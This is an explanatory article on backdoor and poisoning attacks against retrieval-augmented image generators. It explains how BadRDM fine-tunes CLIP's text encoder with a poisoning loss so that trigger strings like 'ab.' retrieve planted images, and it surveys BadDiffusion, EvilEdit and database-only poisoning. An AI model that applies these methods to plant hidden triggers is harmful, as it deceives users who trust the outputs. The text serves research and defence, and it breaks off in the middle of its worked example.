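# Poisoning attacks and defences for retrieval-augmented image generators

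## How image generators use retrieved pictures

A retrieval-augmented diffusion model (RDM) is an image generator that works from existing pictures as well as the user's prompt. A search component called the retriever finds the few pictures in an external collection, the retrieval database, that best match the prompt. The generator then uses the prompt and these pictures to produce a new image. The first diffusion models of this kind date from 2022, and by 2026 the idea had spread to systems that search the open web for reference pictures. Because the output depends on the retrieved pictures, a person who can change the database or the retriever can change the generated images without altering the generator's weights.

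### Diffusion and the search space

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from images. To train one, developers take a real image $x_0$ and blend it with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from almost 1 towards 0 as the step number $t$ rises to its maximum $T$ (1,000 in the first RDMs), so $x_T$ is almost pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise that the network predicts, often for 50 or 100 steps. *Prototype-Guided Diffusion* (Faye, Azzag and Lebbah, 2025) gives the full derivation. Many diffusion models, including the RDM, do all this on a compressed version of the image (the "latent"), which a decoder expands into pixels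 at the end.

The network can also take further inputs at every step, called conditions, such as a text prompt. An RDM adds retrieved pictures as conditions, and to find them it needs a way to compare a sentence with an image.

That is the job of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and that most of these systems use as their retriever. It consists of a text encoder and an image encoder. Both turn their input into an embedding, a list of numbers of the same fixed length (512 in the version that the first RDM used). CLIP's developers trained the pair on captioned pictures with a contrastive loss, which pulls a picture and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The words "a photo of a zebra" and an actual photo of a zebra therefore land near each other in one shared space. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors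 and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Nearest-neighbour search scores the database entries against the prompt by this measure and keeps the *k* with the highest scores.

Suppose embeddings had only three coordinates, roughly representing "cat", "sofa" and "outdoors", and the prompt "a cat on a sofa" had the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). The database holds four pictures. All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

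| Database image | Embedding | Cosine with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cat lying on a sofa | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Cat in a garden | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Empty sofa | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Tractor in a field | (0, 0, 1) | 0.00 |

With *k* = 2 the search returns the two cats. With *k* = 4 it also returns the tractor, because a plain nearest-neighbour search ranks pictures without requiring a minimum score. When *k* = 2, any new picture that scores above 0.64 replaces the garden cat in the results, even if it isn't a perfect match.

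The coordinates of real embeddings have no clear meanings, and the cosines between text and images are much lower than in this example. A prompt and a picture that fits it typically have a cosine of about 0.3.

### The RDM step by step

The attack literature targets the design that Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues (2022) presented in *Semi-Parametric Neural Image Synthesis*. They trained the model on images without captions. For each training image, the retriever looked up the nearest pictures in a separate database of 20 million image crops, and the network learned to denoise the training image conditioned on the CLIP embeddings of those neighbours. CLIP and the search rule stayed fixed during training. Blattmann and colleagues tried retrieving *k* = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 neighbours and chose 4 for their main model as a compromise between output quality and diversity.

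Text comes in only after training. Since CLIP puts sentences and pictures in the same space, a sentence can stand in for the query image:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding.
2. The retriever compares it with the database and returns the *k* nearest images, in the form of their embeddings.
3. The sampler draws random noise as its starting point.
4. At each denoising step the network takes in the current noisy latent, the step number and the retrieved embeddings, and predicts the noise to remove.
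5. The decoder turns the finished latent into a picture.

The search happens once, before denoising starts, and every denoising step uses the same few embeddings. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* (2026), which introduces the JOB attack, likewise sets *k* to 4.

In symbols, each denoising step draws from

$$p_\theta\big(x_{t-1}\;\big|\;x_t,\;q,\;\xi_k(q,\mathcal D)\big)$$

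where $x_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$ and $x_{t-1}$ the slightly cleaner one that follows. The letter $\theta$ stands for the trained weights of the generator, $q$ for the prompt, $\mathcal D$ for the database, and $\xi_k(q,\mathcal D)$ for the set of *k* images that the search returns when it runs $q$ against $\mathcal D$. Training sets $\theta$ and nothing else in that expression. Blattmann and colleagues remark in a footnote that the database is "essentially a part of the model weights", which is a good way to think about it: editing the database amounts to editing the model.

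The retrieved embeddings enter through cross-attention, a standard mechanism for letting one set of vectors draw on another:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Each position in the noisy latent supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each retrieved embedding supplies a key and a value (a row of $K$ and a row of $V$); $d$ is the length of the keys. The softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into weights that sum to one, and each position receives the weighted average of the values. Every position therefore draws on the same four or so values, and if these all come from pictures of bananas, this layer can only combine information from those pictures.

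A retrieval-augmented image generator can receive the prompt, the retrieved images, or both. Blattmann and colleagues compared three settings: the prompt's CLIP embedding alone, that embedding with its *k* − 1 nearest images, and the *k* nearest images alone. On odd or fictional prompts, the text embedding alone worked best and the images alone worked worst. The images-only setting is the most exposed to poisoning because the prompt affects the result only through which images are retrieved. When the generator receives both text and images, they can disagree, as when the prompt asks for a desk and the retrieved images show bananas. The literature calls this a knowledge conflict.

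*Text-Guided Synthesis of Artistic Images with Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and Ommer, 2022) scaled the design up from 400 million parameters to 1.3 billion and from 20 million database entries to 1.9 billion. The larger model was trained with *k* = 8 and retrieved 19 images per prompt in use, so retrieving four is a convention of the original model and of the tests that copy it.

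### Why developers retrieve at all

Comparisons between generators lean on two numbers. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a large batch of generated images is, as a group, from a batch of real ones. The evaluator passes both batches through an image-recognition network called Inception, fits a Gaussian distribution to each batch's features, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

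with $\mu_r,\Sigma_r$ the mean and covariance of the real features and $\mu_g,\Sigma_g$ those of the generated ones. Lower is better. FID carries no information about whether any single picture fits its prompt. For that, evaluators use CLIP similarity, the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of a text and of an image, averaged over many examples. Some papers multiply it by 100, so 0.33 and 33 are the same score.

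The original argument for retrieval was that a generator needs fewer parameters if it can look up what things look like instead of storing that information. RDM, with 400 million parameters, achieved a better FID than ADM, a diffusion model with 554 million, when both generated ImageNet-style pictures without labels. But retrieval-augmented generators aren't always smaller. Google's Re-Imagen has about 3.6 billion parameters, compared with 3 billion for Imagen, the plain generator it was modelled on.

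*Re-Imagen* used retrieval for a different purpose, to draw rare subjects. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that text-to-image models either invented an appearance for uncommon things, such as the Chortai (a dog breed) and picarones (a food), or drew a more common relative instead. On a test set they built for such cases, human raters judged Re-Imagen's pictures faithful and realistic for about 80% of prompts, at least 30% better than Imagen, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Most of the gain was on infrequent subjects. On ordinary captions from the COCO dataset, Re-Imagen improved only slightly on Imagen, with an FID of 6.88 against 7.27.

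Changing the database can also move a finished model into a new domain. Blattmann and colleagues took an RDM trained on ImageNet photographs, replaced its database with 138,000 artworks from WikiArt, and got images that looked like artworks, with no further training. Rombach and colleagues swapped in databases of single art styles and compared the results with those from adding "in the style of" to the prompt. In almost every case, a style classifier recognised the intended style more reliably when it came from the database. The classifier was right only 77% of the time, so this evidence is decent but not strong. These experiments matter for security because an attacker who alters the database to change the images uses the same property as a developer who swaps it to get oil paintings.

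Retrieval also has drawbacks. Faye and colleagues list storage, search delay and dependence on a frozen CLIP, and propose a generator that learns a compact set of visual prototypes instead of using a database. The objection about delay looks weak, because Blattmann and colleagues measured about 0.95 milliseconds to find 20 neighbours among 20 million entries. The objection about storage is stronger. A million 512-number embeddings take about 2 gigabytes, and at the same precision the 1.9 billion longer embeddings of the larger RDM would take nearly 6 terabytes.

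### What reaches the generator

Retrieval-augmented generators differ most in how much information from a retrieved picture reaches the generated image. In its simplest setting, the RDM uses only the pictures' CLIP embeddings. An embedding of 512 numbers captures the subject and general style but little fine detail.

*KNN-Diffusion* (2022), which appeared at about the same time, gives the generator the prompt's embedding as well as the retrieved image embeddings. According to the survey *Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025), the model trains on image embeddings and their nearest neighbours, and when generating an image it uses the prompt's text embedding to search for similar image embeddings.

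Re-Imagen runs each retrieved picture and its caption through the same half of the network that processes the noisy image. The noisy image then attends to the resulting feature maps, which keep far more spatial detail than a CLIP embedding does. Re-Imagen's search can use CLIP or BM25, a formula for matching keywords between texts. With BM25, whether the search finds a picture depends only on the caption stored with it.

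Chen and colleagues also ran into the problem of balance. Diffusion models commonly exaggerate the effect of a condition by comparing predictions with and without it, a technique called classifier-free guidance. With two conditions, they found, the ordinary version often let one swamp the other. Their remedy alternates between two adjusted predictions. The one that strengthens the prompt is

$$\hat\epsilon_p = w_p\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_p,c_n,t)-(w_p-1)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_n,t)$$

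where $c_p$ is the prompt, $c_n$ the retrieved neighbours and $w_p$ a weight. Its counterpart swaps the roles of $c_p$ and $c_n$ and strengthens the neighbours. At each step the sampler picks the prompt version with probability $\eta$ and the neighbour version otherwise. A developer who sets $\eta$ is in effect deciding how far to trust the database.

*PixARG* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the retrieved picture most directly, by starting the denoising from it. The system scores each patch of the picture against the prompt, then adds light noise where the match is good and heavy noise where it is poor. Since much of the image is already in place, it needs 15 denoising steps instead of 50. The paper's claim that this is the first framework to use pixel-level information from retrieved images is too broad, because Re-Imagen already encoded the raw pixels of its references. PixARG's novelty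 seems to be that it starts from a partly noised retrieved picture and varies the noise from patch to patch.

Xin and colleagues also re-ran the older designs on a common base, Stable Diffusion 1.4, with prompts from the LAION dataset:

| System | Steps | Seconds per image | FID | CLIP similarity (×100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, no retrieval | 50 | 0.883 | 11.49 | 33.10 |
| RDM | 50 | 0.890 | 11.31 | 32.98 |
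| KNN-Diffusion | 50 | 0.869 | 13.14 | 32.55 |
| Re-Imagen | 50 | 1.313 | 11.09 | 32.71 |
| PixARG | 15 | 0.367 | 6.78 | 33.43 |
| Retrieved photograph, unaltered | none | not given | 4.40 | 32.34 |

The bottom row shows that FID can mislead. Returning the retrieved photograph unchanged gives the best score, because FID measures how closely the output resembles real photographs. Some of PixARG's advantage on FID probably has the same cause.

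The three 2022 designs perform about the same as a generator without retrieval, or worse. Xin and colleagues adapted these designs themselves and tested them on general prompts, whereas Re-Imagen, for instance, was built for rare subjects. Even so, the results give little reason to assume that a modern generator gains much on everyday prompts from a handful of CLIP embeddings.

### Retrieval in 2025 and 2026

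More recent systems often use an existing generator without retraining it. *Retrieval Augmented Comic Image Generation* (2025) divides the field into training-based methods, such as Re-Imagen and KNN-Diffusion, and training-free ones. *ImageRAG* (Shalev-Arkushin, Gal and colleagues, 2025), a training-free method, first has an ordinary text-to-image model attempt the prompt. A vision-language model (a chatbot-style model that can read images) then compares the attempt with the prompt and identifies what is missing. The system retrieves pictures of the missing things and gives them as references to a generator that already accepts image inputs. A developer can therefore add retrieval to an existing model with little work and without training an RDM.

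Other systems change the search or the kind of generator. *RealRAG* (2025) uses contrastive learning to improve retrieval for realistic images, and had people rate its images and those of the original generators for realism on a scale of 1 to 7. *AR-RAG* (2025) uses an autoregressive generator, which builds an image piece by piece, and retrieves small image patches at each step instead of searching once at the start. *ImageRAGTurbo*, by Qiu, Ramshankar and colleagues, applies retrieval to diffusion models that need only one to four steps and lose quality as a result. Six of the seven authors work at Amazon's search division, which suggests commercial interest.

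The larger change is that agents now search the web for reference pictures. *Gen-Searcher* (March 2026) trains an agent to search over several rounds, read what it finds, and give the generator a rewritten prompt and reference images. Image searches for recent news subjects return many look-alikes, a problem that Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) address in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*. Their agent, Ranger-8B, identifies the subject through text search, checks candidate images against several sources, and then crops a clean reference image. The checking step is designed for accidental mix-ups. A planted image could be harder to catch, because an attacker who can plant one picture may also be able to plant the sources that corroborate it.

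Xin and colleagues also tested PixARG with Google Image Search in place of its fixed, curated database. CLIP similarity still rose by 0.28 points over plain Stable Diffusion, slightly less than with the database, which they attributed to low-quality and irrelevant search results. In a separate test, PixARG improved on the baseline even when the retrieved picture hardly matched the prompt. Neither result is much evidence about poisoning, because attackers choose pictures that match the prompt well.

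The original RDM, a 2022 design, is now used mainly in research. Xin and colleagues use it as a baseline, and the JOB experiments attack two versions of it that differ in their samplers. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* opens with the claim that retrieval-augmented diffusion models are increasingly deployed across applications, but the applications listed in its supplement (human motion, text-to-3D, time-series forecasting and a few more) are all research papers. Retrieval is clearly spreading, but there is little evidence that products use the RDM's architecture, and any conclusion about web-searching agents drawn from attacks on the RDM is an inference.

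### The vocabulary of an attack

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In a text-to-image system, the trigger is a word or phrase in the prompt. In the JOB experiments, adding the trigger "with a casually yellow treat" to "a photo of desk" makes the system retrieve planted pictures of bananas and generate a banana. Prompts without the trigger should give normal results, because visibly spoiled everyday output would soon expose the attack. Attack studies therefore also report FID and CLIP similarity on clean prompts.

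The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts whose output shows what the attacker wanted. Papers differ in how they judge outputs, so their ASRs aren't directly comparable. A triggered prompt can retrieve all the attacker's images and still produce a picture that mostly follows the user's words, particularly when the generator receives the prompt along with the images. The JOB supplement therefore reports separate rates for retrieval (ASR-r) and generation (ASR-g).

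## Which parts an attacker can reach

An attacker can try to control an RDM's output through six of its parts. These come from different suppliers, and each gives a different kind of control.

| Part | Usual supplier | What control of it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Database images | Whoever compiles the collection (the original RDM used crops from the public OpenImages dataset) | Adding pictures for the generator to work from, provided that they win the search |
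| Stored embeddings | Whoever encodes the collection and publishes the files | The same, plus inserting vectors that match no real picture |
| Retriever's text encoder | OpenAI, as half of CLIP | Sending a chosen prompt to any region of the database |
| Retriever's image encoder | OpenAI, as the other half | Moving pictures around the shared space, if someone encodes them afterwards |
| Retrieved set | The search software, at the moment of use | Replacing the results for any prompt outright |
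| Generator's weights | The lab that trained the model, or someone who fine-tuned it | Any behaviour, with or without retrieval |

A user's copy of the RDM sampling script on Hugging Face loads the embeddings from one folder, a ready-made search index from another, and CLIP separately, by version name. For a text prompt it needs only CLIP's text encoder, because whoever built the database already ran the image encoder. The index returns row numbers, which the script uses to look up the embeddings it passes to the generator. An attacker who overwrote rows in the embedding file could therefore change what the generator receives without disrupting the search.

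The script encodes each prompt once, then uses the embedding as the search query and passes it to the generator with the retrieved embeddings. A change to the text encoder therefore affects both retrieval and generation. Retrieval is off by default, in which case a poisoned database has no effect, but a poisoned text encoder could still affect the generated image.

### Backdoors in the generator itself

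The older attacks on diffusion models plant their backdoors in the generator or in the text encoder that feeds it. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) presented BadDiffusion, which they describe as the first study of the problem, although they mention an existing attack that alters only a text encoder. The generators they attacked take no text prompt, so the trigger is a visual pattern in the starting noise. In one example, a model trained on faces generates normal faces from ordinary noise but a particular picture of a cat from noise containing a pair of eyeglasses.

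BadDiffusion plants this behaviour by changing how training images turn into noise. For the poisoned share of the training data, the noisy image becomes

$$x'_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y+\left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right)r+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $y$ is the attacker's target and $r$ is a training image with the trigger pasted onto it. Ordinary diffusion training lacks the middle term. At early steps $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 and the formula gives nearly the pure target. At the last steps $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 0, and the result is noise centred on the triggered image. A network that learns to reverse this process learns a route from triggered noise to the target, while the clean share of the data teaches it the normal route. Chou and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the data was enough, and that an attacker could fine-tune a clean model for a few epochs instead of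 training a new one. The attacker does need control of both the training data and the loss function, and must then persuade somebody to download the result.

Other attacks put the trigger in the prompt. Three of them recur in this literature:

- *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) uses as its trigger a Cyrillic character that looks like a Latin one. The attacker trains a replacement text encoder that gives normal embeddings for clean prompts and the attacker's chosen embeddings for triggered ones.
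- BadT2I (2023) fine-tunes the diffusion network on poisoned pairs of text and images. Its versions add a patch to the picture, replace an object or change the style.
- EvilEdit (2024) edits the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn a prompt into keys and values, so that the trigger produces the keys and values of the target.

The benchmark that Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, built puts nine such attacks and four defences into one framework. For prompt triggers that swap one piece of content for another, the attacker's objective reduces to

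$$\mathcal L=\alpha\sum\big\lVert\hat M(y_{\mathrm{tr}},\epsilon)-M(y_{\mathrm{tar}},\epsilon)\big\rVert^2+\gamma\sum\big\lVert\hat M(y,\epsilon)-M(y,\epsilon)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the clean model, $\hat M$ the backdoored one, $y$ a clean prompt, $y_{\mathrm{tr}}$ the same prompt with the trigger, and $y_{\mathrm{tar}}$ the prompt whose picture the attacker wants. The first term makes triggered prompts produce that picture, and the second keeps the output for clean prompts unchanged. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the two terms.

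Lin and colleagues ran the three prompt attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, trying to turn dogs into cats. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each image contained the cat and how much of the rest of the prompt it still showed.

| Attack | ASR | Rest of prompt preserved | Time to plant | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | 96.8% | 5.5% | 4.8 minutes | 25,600 |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 82.2% | 3.9 hours | 500 |
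| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17 seconds | 0 |

*Rickrolling the Artist* nearly always produced the cat but lost almost everything else in the prompt. BadT2I did poorly on this task, although it succeeded 99.6% of the time at adding a patch and 91.3% of the time at turning pictures black and white. Lin and colleagues suggest that a target is easier to plant when it doesn't conflict with the prompt. A person who already has the weights can plant a backdoor in 17 seconds, so the obstacle is getting access to the weights rather than computing power.

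The attacker must also be able to insert the trigger. Aiken, Branco and colleagues argue in *TEMPO-Diffusion* (June 2026) that attacks like BadDiffusion have little practical value because an attacker can't reach the starting noise on a victim's machine. Their own attack needs no trigger at generation time. The attacker trains a generator for a specialised subject such as traffic signs and uploads it to a model-hosting site, where a victim downloads it to make training data for a classifier. While training the generator, the attacker adds a pattern to the noise only within a limited window of diffusion steps, and the model learns to pair that pattern with altered pictures for one class of image.

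The finished model then produces some altered pictures from ordinary noise. In the tests, the alteration was a magenta square, chosen because software could count it easily. With the standard sampler, the square appeared in 2.7% to 28.5% of images of the victim class, depending on the dataset and the version of the attack, and in almost no images of other classes. Aiken and colleagues call the effect on FID negligible, but with a faster sampler, FID on one dataset rose by as much as 3.16. They report that classifiers trained on the generated images inherited the backdoor, and *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) also exploits this route. The attack solves the trigger problem, but the attacker still has to train the generator.

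### What a retrieval attack needs instead

*Retrievals Can Be Detrimental* (Fang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) introduced BadRDM, an attack that leaves the generator unchanged. The attacker adds a few target images to the database and fine-tunes the retriever's text encoder so that prompts containing the trigger retrieve them. The generator then works as trained but uses the attacker's images.

Fang and colleagues call BadRDM "contactless" and place it in a black-box setting. *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey by Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025), defines a black-box attacker as one who sees only a diffusion model's outputs, and a white-box attacker as one who has its parameters, architecture and code. BadRDM's attacker is black-box only towards the generator, since they have full access to the retriever and must also get the victim to install the altered version.

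| Attack | What the attacker must control | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | The generator's training data and loss | A pattern in the starting noise |
| BadT2I | Fine-tuning of the diffusion network | A trigger in the prompt |
| EvilEdit | The finished weights | A trigger in the prompt |
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | The text encoder that feeds the generator | A look-alike letter in the prompt |
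| TEMPO-Diffusion | The generator's training data and loss | Nothing; it happens in a share of outputs |
| BadRDM | The retriever's text encoder and, for the full effect, the database | A trigger in the prompt |
| Database-only attacks such as JOB | Some of the database images | A prompt that already lies near the planted pictures |

Like *Rickrolling the Artist*, BadRDM replaces a text encoder and leaves the denoising network unchanged, so the two attacks are more alike than the word "contactless" suggests. The script on Hugging Face uses one prompt embedding for both the search and the generator, so a user who installed BadRDM's encoder there would also send a poisoned embedding straight to the generator, as in the older attack. But the attack works through the retrieved pictures alone. When Fang and colleagues attacked a version of the RDM that receives no prompt embedding, the attack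 success rate was 95.5%, compared with 96.4% for the version that does.

The main advantage of attacking the retriever is that the attacker doesn't need to know which generator the victim uses. Fang and colleagues say their method threatens any diffusion model that uses the poisoned components. This claim is an extrapolation, because they tested several retrievers but only forms of the RDM as generators. It also can apply only to generators that accept embeddings from the retriever's space.

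### The supply-chain argument

BadRDM's threat model rests on three premises:

1. Users download a database together with the retriever made for it.
2. The supplier may be unverified, and malicious.
3. Nobody inspects the retrieved images.

Users with limited resources may download an existing retrieval database and its matching retriever from an open-source platform, because building a large database is expensive. The RDM's own code, however, loads the retriever separately. Following the instructions in the GitHub repository *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the user picks one of 11 databases with a command option and, for OpenImages, runs a script to build the search index. The sampling script loads CLIP by name, whichever database the user picks. A supplier of a poisoned retriever would therefore have to give the user a reason to use it instead of the one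 the script loads.

BadRDM's design strengthens the objection. Fang and colleagues trained only the text encoder and froze the image encoder, so the embeddings in their poisoned database are the same as those the original CLIP would produce. A user could pair that database with OpenAI's text encoder and get a working system without the backdoor. Fang and colleagues accept that their attack fails with a clean retriever, but say this lies outside the setting they study. With the poisoned retriever and a clean database, however, the ASR was still 81.2%, presumably because the clean database already held suitable pictures. The attack can therefore work even if the user accepts only the retriever.

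Their appendix defends the scenario by describing a service provider who offers a personalised database with a retriever optimised for it. This is plausible, though they name no such provider. The appendix also cites four attacks on text-answering systems as precedents for adversaries who may manipulate both the retriever and the data. At least one of them, *Phantom* (2024), is a poor fit because it is a precedent only for poisoning the data. It relies on a planted document that the retriever fetches only when a query contains a natural trigger such as "LeBron James", and it worked on NVIDIA's Chat-with-RTX, a commercial product that the attackers treated as a black box.

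A closer precedent is *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024), in which a poisoned text retriever behaves normally on clean queries and returns planted passages when a trigger appears. Such precedents show that researchers have made the same assumption before, but they are little evidence of what users of image generators download.

The premise that the supplier may be unverified is easier to accept. A pseudonymous developer, afiaka87, put a ready-to-run RDM, *retrieval-augmented-diffusion*, on the hosting site Replicate, where it has been run about 38,400 times. Chou and colleagues make the same point about generators, using the example of Waifu Diffusion, a third party's fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion. These examples suggest that people rely on software from strangers, not that either supplier did anything wrong. Cautious users can instead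 download weights from the original authors' server, which is linked from *retrieval augmented diffusion models* on GitHub.

A stronger objection is that a malicious supplier may not need BadRDM. A supplier of the whole package, such as a hosting service, can alter the generator directly, and EvilEdit does that in seconds. The reply in the appendix is that BadRDM matters when the victim already owns a diffusion model that the attacker can't alter. This is right, but it limits the threat to people who trust their generator and take the retriever from someone they have no reason to trust. Developers who add retrieval to an existing generator could be in that group.

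The claim that nobody inspects the retrieved images fits the existing software well. The script on Hugging Face saves the finished pictures but doesn't display the retrieved ones. Although there are only four retrieved pictures per prompt, Fang and colleagues argue that checking them all by hand is impractical in automated systems that handle many requests, and say that research on retrieval attacks commonly assumes this. Their argument applies only to human checking, and they suggest that a vision-language model could filter a database for harmful content. Inspecting the retrieved images matters less for someone making a single picture by hand, who would easily notice a gun in the output instead of the frying egg they requested. The assumption matters most where nobody looks at either the retrieved images or the output.

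### Databases that contain no pictures

A supplier can also make inspection much harder by publishing only the embeddings. This wouldn't look suspicious, because Blattmann and colleagues encode their database with CLIP to avoid the far greater storage and computation that raw images need, and the script on Hugging Face routinely loads saved embeddings.

A person can't tell from an embedding what the image shows, because the embeddings of a handgun photograph and a teapot photograph both look like rows of decimals. An image filter can't check the embedding either, because it has no image to examine. The user can still query the database, for example by searching for "a gun" with a clean copy of CLIP. But the user would have to guess what the attacker planted, and a collection of 20 million photographs probably contains guns already. BadRDM adds four entries to a database of that size, a poisoning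 rate of 0.00002%.

The files that the script loads include an image number and crop coordinates for each entry. If the original collection is public, a user could look up the picture, encode it again and compare the result with the stored embedding. An attacker can write false image numbers, but the comparison would then fail. The comparison would also fail, or be impossible, if the supplier never published the source pictures, as might happen with a personalised database.

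Publishing only embeddings may also give the attacker more freedom. BadRDM's four entries come from images made with Stable Diffusion, but the generator accepts any vector of the right length, and Blattmann and colleagues showed that it can work directly from the embedding of a sentence. An attacker could in principle add the embedding of a target sentence to the database, or a vector tuned to be retrieved for more queries than any photograph's embedding would be. These attacks are inferred from the design and have not been tested.

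### An attacker who can only add pictures

A weaker attacker can't alter the retriever and can only add pictures to the database, or to web pages that a search might reach. This attacker can't make an arbitrary string such as "ab." fetch a particular image, because a clean CLIP has learned no connection between the two. The planted picture is retrieved only if CLIP ranks it among the closest matches to the query.

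Text systems have the same difficulty. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) notes that earlier database poisoning required the attacker to anticipate the victim's exact query, which limits such attacks where queries are unpredictable. It therefore combines poisoned passages with prompt injection, which inserts extra instructions into what the model reads. For images, JOB avoids the problem by choosing a trigger phrase that already steers retrieval towards the planted pictures.

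How much competition a planted picture faces depends on the subject. A database of 20 million crops has many close matches for "a cat on a sofa" and perhaps none for an obscure dog breed. Retrieval helped Re-Imagen most on rare subjects, so the prompts that benefit most from retrieval may also be the easiest to poison. Small databases should be easier targets for the same reason. These papers report no tests comparing rare subjects with common ones, so both points are inferences.

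There is little evidence on how an outsider would get poisoned pictures into the database. Fang and colleagues did not need to measure this, because their attacker owns the database. *Phantom* assumes the attacker can already write to the knowledge base, so its success against Chat-with-RTX shows what happens after a poisoned document arrives, but not how hard it is to deliver one. The original RDM's database is a fixed file, so an outsider would have to compromise its publisher or get pictures into the source collection before anyone encodes it. A collection that accepts uploads would be easier to reach. The open web is easier still, since anyone can publish a picture there, but the picture then has to rank well in an image search and pass any checks the searching agent makes.

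## How a poisoned contrastive loss ties a trigger to chosen images

BadRDM ties a string such as "ab." to the target images by continuing CLIP's training with an altered version of CLIP's loss that keeps much of the original.

### Ordinary contrastive training

Each training step uses a batch of $N$ captioned pictures. The image encoder turns the pictures into embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_N$, and the text encoder turns the captions into embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_N$. The step then computes the cosine similarity between every picture and every caption. With $N=96$ that makes 9,216 similarities, of which 96 belong to matching pairs. Nobody has to label the mismatches, because each picture is treated as mismatched with every caption in the batch except its own.

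Each similarity then passes through an exponential:

$$S(v,t)=\exp\!\big(\cos(v,t)/\tau\big)$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences count. At $\tau=0.1$, raising a cosine by 0.1 multiplies $S$ by 2.7, while at $\tau=1$ it multiplies $S$ by only 1.1. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{benign}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{S(v_i,t_i)}{\sum_{j}S(v_i,t_j)}+\log\frac{S(v_i,t_i)}{\sum_{j}S(v_j,t_i)}\right]$$

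The first fraction is the share of picture $i$'s total similarity to the batch's captions that goes to its own caption. The second is the share of caption $i$'s total similarity to the batch's pictures that goes to its own picture. The loss approaches zero only when both shares approach 1 for every pair, so training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) gives a single fraction of this type, called InfoNCE, as the usual contrastive loss.

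### The poisoning loss

Fang and colleagues start from a finished CLIP and keep the ordinary loss, which they call the benign loss. They add a poisoning loss that applies only to captions with the trigger. For each caption in a batch, such as "a laptop on the table", the attacker makes a copy with the trigger in front. Let $t'_i$ be the embedding of that copy and $\bar v_{\text{tar}}$ the average embedding of the target images:

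$$\mathcal L_{\text{poi}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{S(\bar v_{\text{tar}},t'_i)}{S(\bar v_{\text{tar}},t'_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{N}S(v_j,t'_i)}$$

In contrastive learning terms, the triggered caption is the anchor, the item that the others are compared with. Training pulls it toward the positive, which is the average of the target images, and pushes it away from the negatives, which are the $N$ ordinary pictures in the batch. The negatives include the picture that belongs to the clean caption, so training pushes "ab. a laptop on the table" away from the photograph of the actual laptop.

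The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{benign}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{poi}}$$

Without the poisoning loss, the text encoder would ignore the trigger and place the triggered caption near laptops. The benign loss is also needed, because the encoder could otherwise send every caption to the target, triggered or not. Since the two losses require opposite results for inputs that differ only in the trigger, the encoder can satisfy both only by making its output depend on the trigger. When Fang and colleagues removed the benign loss, however, clean images got only somewhat worse, so the danger was milder in practice than this argument suggests.

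The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.05 in the second half of training. Such a small weight is probably enough because the poisoning task is simple. Every triggered caption must move to the same target, whereas the benign loss must keep hundreds of thousands of different captions close to their own images.

The attack needs no unusual resources. Fang and colleagues trained for ten passes over 500,000 captioned pictures from Conceptual Captions, a public dataset of about three million, using RTX 3090s, which are consumer graphics cards. The attacker doesn't need CLIP's original training data or captions for the retrieval database. By default, the training plants two triggers. The paper's main text gives "ab." as the trigger, while the appendix lists "cf." and "gg.", each written twice. All are short strings that an ordinary prompt is unlikely to contain.

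### A worked example

This example has one triggered caption and only two negatives, the caption's own picture and a random one, and uses Fang and colleagues' temperature of 0.1. The similarities below are invented, but the target's rise of 0.55 matches the average rise they measured.

| Picture | Cosine before | $S$ before | Share before | Cosine after | $S$ after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
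| Target (average) | 0.20 | 7.39 | 24.5% | 0.75 | 1,808 | 99.8% |
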